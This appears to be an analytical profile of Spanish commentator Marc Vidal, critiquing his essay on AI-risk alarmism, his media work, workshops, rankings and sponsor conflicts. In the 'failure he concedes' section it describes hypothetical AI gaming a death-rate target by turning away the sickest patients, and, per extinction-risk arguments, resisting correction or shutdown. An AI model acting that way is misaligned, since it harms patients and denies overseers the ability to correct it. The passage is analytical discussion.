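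Vidal lists five groups that he says gain from talk of an AI apocalypse. AI companies get the best possible advertisement for the power of their software, and rules that only established firms can afford to follow. Regulators get budgets, posts and relevance. Academics and public speakers get professorships, papers, talks and subscribers, and Vidal admits that he moves in those circles himself. The media get more clicks from extinction than from productivity statistics. Politicians can legislate against the apocalypse without losing votes, but would lose them over laws on jobs, the electricity that data centres use or who controls the infrastructure.

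Much of this is plausible, and it is a good reason not to take a company's word for how dangerous its product is. But it isn't a reason to think the warning is false, since a company can profit from a true warning. A company can also gain by calling its product safe, because that reassures customers and keeps regulators away. Yann LeCun, whom Vidal links to later in the post, led AI research at Meta for years while dismissing fears of extinction. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk that Vidal cites, but so did many university researchers with no AI model to sell.

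Vidal has commercial incentives too, since he works as a consultant and speaker and sells sponsorship, but they don't prove him wrong either. Only the arguments and evidence can settle the dispute.

His point about regulation deserves more weight. Legal advice, documentation and testing cost a company of ten people nearly as much as they cost a company of ten thousand, so strict rules can protect large firms from competition even if nobody intended them to. His example, the European Union's AI Act, only partly fits. The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, two years before the extinction statement, and most of its obligations concern ordinary uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Negotiators later added duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, but those fall mainly on the largest developers.

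His complaint about neglected problems also has merit. Lawmakers have limited time, and while the public debates whether a machine will "wake up", he writes, others are dividing up land, energy, data and public contracts. These decisions are hard to reverse and affect people now. But talk of extinction may not be why these problems are neglected. Politicians avoided telling voters about unpopular costs long before AI, and a government can regulate data centres and dangerous models at the same time.

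### The timing of alarms and the older scares

Vidal adds that the timing of the alarms is suspicious. He says that a researcher resigns on ethical grounds, or experts sign a letter, almost always a few weeks before a funding round or a flotation, when a company first sells shares to the public. The events he links to don't support this. The resignation is that of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in May 2023, and the letter is the extinction statement from the same month. The financial events are OpenAI's record funding round, which closed around the start of April 2026, and news of its flotation in June 2026. These came about three years after the resignation and the letter, and Hinton had not been working for OpenAI.

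Better examples may exist, but AI companies raise money so often that almost any warning will come shortly before some deal. To show a pattern, Vidal would have to list the warnings and the deals and find that they coincide more often than chance would explain.

He then compares fears about AI with earlier scares about technology. News programmes introduced the internet as a sewer of viruses and predators, and people said that mobile phones would cause tumours, social networks would destroy public debate, television would atrophy the brain and radio would manipulate the masses. He writes that all these technologies caused real problems, but none like the ones that people were paid to predict.

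That oversimplifies even the examples on his own list. Viruses and online predators were real problems, and many people think social networks damaged public debate. The list also covers only communication technologies. It leaves out asbestos and leaded petrol, where the warnings were correct and companies with money at stake played them down. His best example is the mobile phone, because he links to a report of a 2024 study, commissioned by the World Health Organization, that found no connection with brain cancer. Researchers settled that question by studying the phones and the tumours rather than by asking who profited from the fear.

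### Another person with a better AI

Vidal says the greatest risk of AI is still another human being who uses it better than you, or has access to a better system, and builds better medicine, a better economy and better robots with it. This extends the "Reworld" slogan from employees to companies and countries. He concludes that a moratorium on AI development would not solve the problem.

This is a reasonable description of competition, and a country that stopped alone could well fall behind. But his examples are odd choices to illustrate danger, since a rival's better medicine can also cure your own patients. Someone using a powerful system to build a weapon would be a much greater threat, and people who worry about existential risk include that in their case. So calling humans the main risk doesn't by itself rule out a catastrophe.

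### The failure he concedes

Vidal concedes that, hypothetically, a very capable system could do more harm than the problem it was meant to solve. This could happen through what researchers call a specification failure, in which a system causes a result nobody wanted by doing exactly what it was told. In his example, a system asked to reduce deaths from a disease stops treating the sickest patients because that improves the death rate.

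The example works only if the hospital measures deaths among the patients it treats. Suppose it treats 100 people, 20 of them severely ill. Ten of those 20 die, along with two of the other 80, so the death rate is 12%. If the system turns away the 20 severe cases, two of the remaining 80 die and the rate falls to 2.5%. Total deaths rise, because some of the ten severe patients whom treatment would have saved now die too, but the hospital's rate excludes the patients it turned away.

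Vidal supports the point with European climate policy. He writes that climate change is real but that the measures against it destroyed much of Europe's industrial competitiveness and cost more than climate change itself. He links to articles about the 2024 competitiveness report by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. Draghi warned about high energy prices, but he also blamed Europe's weakness in technology and its dependence on imported gas, and he treated clean energy as an opportunity if Europe managed it well. Vidal gives no estimate of what unchecked climate change would cost, which he would need to support his comparison.

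Vidal concludes from this that people should focus on badly specified goals rather than extinction. But people worried about extinction cite specification failure as one of the main ways it could happen. Their argument doesn't require the machine to become conscious or malicious, and neither does Vidal's, which is that the failure comes from obeying the instruction to the letter. They add that a system with enough power to act in the world might pursue a badly chosen goal on a huge scale, and might resist correction because being switched off would stop it from reaching the goal.

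Vidal doesn't raise the serious objections he could make to that extra step, which are that hospitals have doctors who would notice the untreated patients, that institutions would shut the system down, and that a local disaster is very far from the end of humanity. One of his own remarks also counts against these objections. He writes that the more capable the system is, the better it finds such shortcuts and the later people detect the error.

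## Broadcasting, public speaking and sponsorship

Vidal has presented programmes on Spanish public television, has a slot on a national radio show and runs a YouTube channel with more than a million subscribers. He also earns money from talks, workshops and sponsors, and some of those sponsors sell the technology he comments on.

### Television

According to HiCue Speakers, Vidal presented and directed "Economía de Bolsillo" ("Pocket economics") and "Economía de Futuro" ("Economics of the future") on the public broadcaster TVE. Thinking Heads also says he hosted them, but doesn't mention directing. No page from the broadcaster has been found for either title, so it is unclear when they aired and whether they were full programmes or short segments of another show.

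HiCue lists his other television work as appearances, including on "Liarla Pardo" and "Aruseros" on channels of the private group Atresmedia, "Tot es mou" on the Catalan channel TV3, "Trece al Día" on Trece, and "Good Morning Europe" on Euronews. He has also appeared on Bloomberg, CNN and the Colombian news channel NTN24. Some of this work is several years old. "Liarla Pardo" ended in 2022, and HiCue refers to Euronews as "Euronews NBC", a name from 2017 to 2020, when the American network NBC owned a share of the channel.

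Thinking Heads calls Vidal a "regular contributor" to Bloomberg, CNN and Euronews, while HiCue says only that he appeared on them. HiCue's description is safer to rely on, because an agency selling a speaker has no reason to play down a regular job at CNN.

### "Salida de Emergencia"

His radio work is better documented. "Salida de Emergencia" ("Emergency exit") is his slot on "Herrera en COPE", the morning show of the national network COPE. Podcast listings show it on air from at least autumn 2024 to July 2026, in segments that seem to last two to four minutes. Vidal typically takes a statistic from the news and argues about what it means.

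In Herrera en COPE's *Marc Vidal, inversor* (2026), Vidal discussed pay in Spain. He began with the tax agency's figure that two thirds of Spanish workers earn less than 30,000 euros a year, explaining that it counts everyone who declares income, including part-time and temporary workers, which increases the share in the lower bands. He was more worried about how few workers earn high salaries. He said only 2.5% earn over 75,000 euros in Spain, against 8% in France and 11% in Germany, and blamed this on an economy of tiny companies that can't pay such salaries.

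His warning about the first figure is sound, but it may also apply to the second. If the 2.5% comes from the same tax data, part-timers lower it too. But the gap with France would probably remain after correcting for this. Even if half the people in the data worked part-time and none of them earned that much, the share among the rest would be 5%.

He is less careful in *Alerta del sector que mas sufre el pluriempleo en España* (2024), an episode of El Podcast de Marc Vidal about people with more than one job. He says their number grew by 43% in a decade, to 585,800, or 2.7% of everyone in work. But total employment in Spain grew by about a quarter over the same decade, so the share of workers with a second job rose only from roughly 2.4% to 2.7%, too little to justify the "alert" in the title.

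The slot can also be openly political. In El Podcast de Marc Vidal's *Salida de emergencia* (2025), Vidal attacks Pedro Sánchez's government for celebrating the reach of the minimum living income, a benefit for poor households. He thinks the government should be ashamed that the number of people who need the benefit rose from about 1.54 million in 2021 to 2.05 million. But Spain only introduced the benefit in 2020, and many households that qualified were slow to claim it, so some of the rise probably came from the benefit reaching more people who were already poor.

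### The talks

On his workshop page, Marc Vidal says he has given more than 1,500 talks in 50 countries, but he doesn't list them. Over two decades, that would be about 75 a year, which is a lot but possible for a professional speaker.

His main talk is "¿Llegas a tiempo al futuro?", roughly "Will you reach the future in time?". HiCue's summary has four themes:

- **Data:** companies can use what they know about customers to serve them better.
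- **AI:** it can make a company's internal processes much more efficient.
- **Products turned into services:** a company can charge for use or results instead of selling an object. A lift manufacturer, for example, could charge a building for every month the lift works.
- **People:** companies need excellent teams, and managers have to decide which skills to encourage.

Much of this is standard advice on digital transformation, so clients are largely paying for the delivery. HiCue describes his style as built on stories, images and sound, and Thinking Heads calls his talks "immersive experiences". Monserrat, the economist who heard him in Palma and had nothing to sell, enjoyed his freshness and his impertinence towards the establishment, and found him friendly and approachable.

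The latest major booking for the talk was Málaga Sun&Tech, a technology and investment event organised by the newspaper Diario SUR. In September, *Marc Vidal se suma a Málaga Sun&Tech* (2026), a paid article in ABC, announced him as a keynote speaker for 18 November. In mid-October, another paid ABC article, *Málaga Sun&Tech presenta un programa que conecta tecnología, inversión y talento* (2026), still listed him as a speaker, alongside specialists in semiconductors and quantum computing.

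The event took place. Canarias7's *Sun&Tech proyecta a Málaga como referente de la innovación tecnológica del sur* (2026), another piece of branded content, describes it afterwards as a success. The headline and summary name no speakers, but Vidal very likely spoke, since he was still one of the main attractions a month earlier. No account of his talk has turned up.

### Rankings in his biographies

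The agencies help to sell these talks with a string of rankings. Vidal's own podcast description, on Podder, repeats several of them.

| Ranking | HiCue Speakers | GSB | Thinking Heads | Podder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn Top Voices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Top 20 LinkedIn influencers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Forbes Top 100 influencers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Top 100 Most Creative People in Business | Yes, as Forbes | Yes, no issuer | Yes, as Forbes | Yes, as Forbes |
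| Top 100 innovative leaders of the 21st century | Yes, no issuer | Yes, no issuer | Yes, no issuer | Yes, no issuer |
| Top 100 Thought Leaders of the World 2024 | No | No | Yes, no issuer | No |

Only the last entry has a year, and none has a position. All of them therefore remain claims by Vidal and his agencies, though some are more plausible than others. LinkedIn does run a Top Voices programme, which began as an annual list and later became a badge. For a time, LinkedIn also gave a lesser badge with a similar name to users who contributed to its articles. Without a year, it is impossible to tell which of these Vidal received.

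The source of the creativity ranking is less clear. "Most Creative People in Business" is a long-running list in the American magazine Fast Company, and GSB does not mention Forbes in connection with the ranking. The Spanish edition of Forbes has also ranked creative businesspeople, so the other biographies may still be right to credit Forbes. The two "Top 100" lists of leaders are the weakest claims, because there is no named issuer to check them with.

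HiCue says the business newspaper *Expansión* chose Vidal as one of the "indispensable" analysts of the new economy, while the podcast description refers to "independent" analysts to follow. The two words also look alike in Spanish, so one is probably a copying error.

### The 2026 workshop

Vidal also sells a day-long workshop with the same title as his main talk, for at most 80 managers, business owners and other senior staff. He advertises eight hours of work between 08:30 and 18:30, with breaks and a working lunch. Companies have to ask for the price.

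The day-long workshop starts with a diagnosis of the job market, then covers cases such as Amazon, IBM and Airbnb, and ends with a plan for each participant. HiCue markets the talk as "inspirational, stimulating and emotional". Vidal says he promises workshop participants a written plan of action to take home, not inspiration.

Participants spend 20 minutes alone on the first of its five exercises, the "Frontera de Bezos" ("Bezos frontier"). They list their five main responsibilities and score each from 1 to 10 by how far a machine could do it. The aim is to separate what a company can automate from what it can't replace. Vidal doesn't explain the name on the page, but he draws on Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, in his April podcast episode on jobs, so it probably comes from something Bezos said.

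Suppose a sales manager gives the monthly report a 9, the sales forecast an 8, routine customer queries a 7, negotiations with big clients a 3 and disputes in the team a 2. The average is 5.8, so the job seems a little over half exposed. But if the report takes half the week, the forecast a fifth and the other three tasks a tenth each, the average weighted by time is 7.3. The exercise as described doesn't include time, although a manager could easily add it.

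The scores also depend on how well participants know what AI can do, and people may rate the tasks they are proud of too favorably. A low score doesn't make anyone irreplaceable either, since a colleague might negotiate just as well. Still, splitting a job into tasks is a sensible start and more useful to a manager than a national forecast about automation.

For the "Mapa GEO", the group looks up participants' companies live on ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service. GEO, or generative engine optimisation, means trying to get a company into the answers that AI systems give. Participants then rate their company's digital transformation from 0 to 100 on the four themes of the talk. In groups of four or five, they redesign a business so that it charges for results. The last exercise is the action plan, which covers the company, the team and the participant, with commitments for the next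 30, 60 and 90 days.

The five exercises add up to 125 minutes, about a quarter of the eight hours. The day is closer to a lecture than Vidal's description of a guided working environment suggests, though the remaining time may include plenty of discussion. He also says every participant can ask questions and present their own case, but the closing hour would allow 45 seconds each if the room were full.

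Vidal promises seven "verifiable" results, which participants check off on a list that they sign themselves. The list can show that a participant wrote a plan, but not whether the plan was good or was carried out. Vidal gives no figures on what earlier participants did afterward.

### The online audience

On his sponsorship page, Marc Vidal reports 1.2 million YouTube subscribers and 742,000 LinkedIn followers as of 3 November 2026. He also says that over the previous 28 days, viewers watched for an average of 8 minutes 27 seconds, and 75.9% of the audience were returning viewers.

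The subscriber and follower counts are public. The viewing figures come from YouTube Studio, the private dashboard for channel owners, so brands have to take his word for them or ask to see the dashboard. A large returning audience is valuable to sponsors because people who come back regularly probably trust him.

Vidal also tells brands that his viewers watch the videos to the end, but his channel's average viewing time makes this doubtful. The three podcast episodes from 2026 with known lengths run for about 24 to 26 minutes, and at least one of them is the soundtrack of a video. If his recent videos are typically that long, the average viewer watches about a third of each one, which is still respectable for a video about economics. Short clips in the channel's statistics could also be lowering the average.

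### Sponsors inside the analysis

Vidal offers brands sponsored messages that he reads himself as part of the analysis in his long videos, rather than in an ad break. A brand can buy a single mention, a campaign lasting several months, or a year as the only ambassador brand in its category. Campaigns can include LinkedIn posts. He charges a fixed fee and promises not to promote a competitor in the same category. Prices and conditions are in a password-protected area for approved applicants.

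A fixed fee is better for viewers than a commission, since Vidal doesn't earn more when one of them signs up. He still has a reason to keep sponsors happy, because they can decide not to renew.

Several of the 16 brands Vidal lists sell AI or cloud computing: Amazon and its cloud business AWS, IBM, the business software company SAP, and Vodafone Business. He doesn't say when each brand worked with him or what it bought.

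IBM and Amazon are on his list of sponsors, on HiCue's list of his consultancy's clients and among the case studies in his workshop. There he cites IBM's hiring pause, a story about how much work AI can take over. That story is good for IBM's sales, though it may sound like bad publicity, because IBM sells AI to other companies. None of this shows that IBM influenced what he says.

The conflict of interest is clearer in his videos about money. In *Ahorrar sin riesgo es perder dinero* (2026), from El Podcast de Marc Vidal, he argues that saving without risk makes people poorer with "mathematical certainty". The sponsor is Trade Republic, an investment platform, so a viewer he convinces has a reason to become its customer. He is roughly right that the euro has lost nearly half its purchasing power in Spain since 2000, but that loss applies to money held as cash. Deposits pay interest, which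 in some years beats inflation, and shares can fall just when a saver needs the money.

Trade Republic also sponsored El Podcast de Marc Vidal's *La paradoja de las pensiones* (2026), in which he says that saving and investing for retirement are no longer optional. The relationship goes back to at least November 2024, when the company sponsored the podcast's *La Desigualdad del Futuro*, on the winners and losers of economic change, where the argument has less to do with the company's product. Vidal's old complaints about Spaniards' dependence on the state suggest that he held all these views before anyone paid him.

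Vidal discloses the sponsorship in all three descriptions, naming the sponsor near the top and linking to it. Viewers can't tell from the label whether the sponsor suggested the subject, saw the script or could ask for changes. His public sponsorship page has no rules on this, or on what he does when a sponsor is in the news. His private conditions may cover these points, but his audience can't read them.

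Vidal admitted in his "fear industry" essay that he belongs to the speaking circuit he criticises. Speakers on that circuit benefit from fear of AI, but his AI sponsors give him a reason to play down the risk of human extinction. On jobs, both interests favour alarm, because a manager who fears being left behind is a likely customer for both a workshop and an AI system. His claims that companies must adopt AI quickly therefore need the most outside evidence, especially in a video that an AI or cloud company has paid for.
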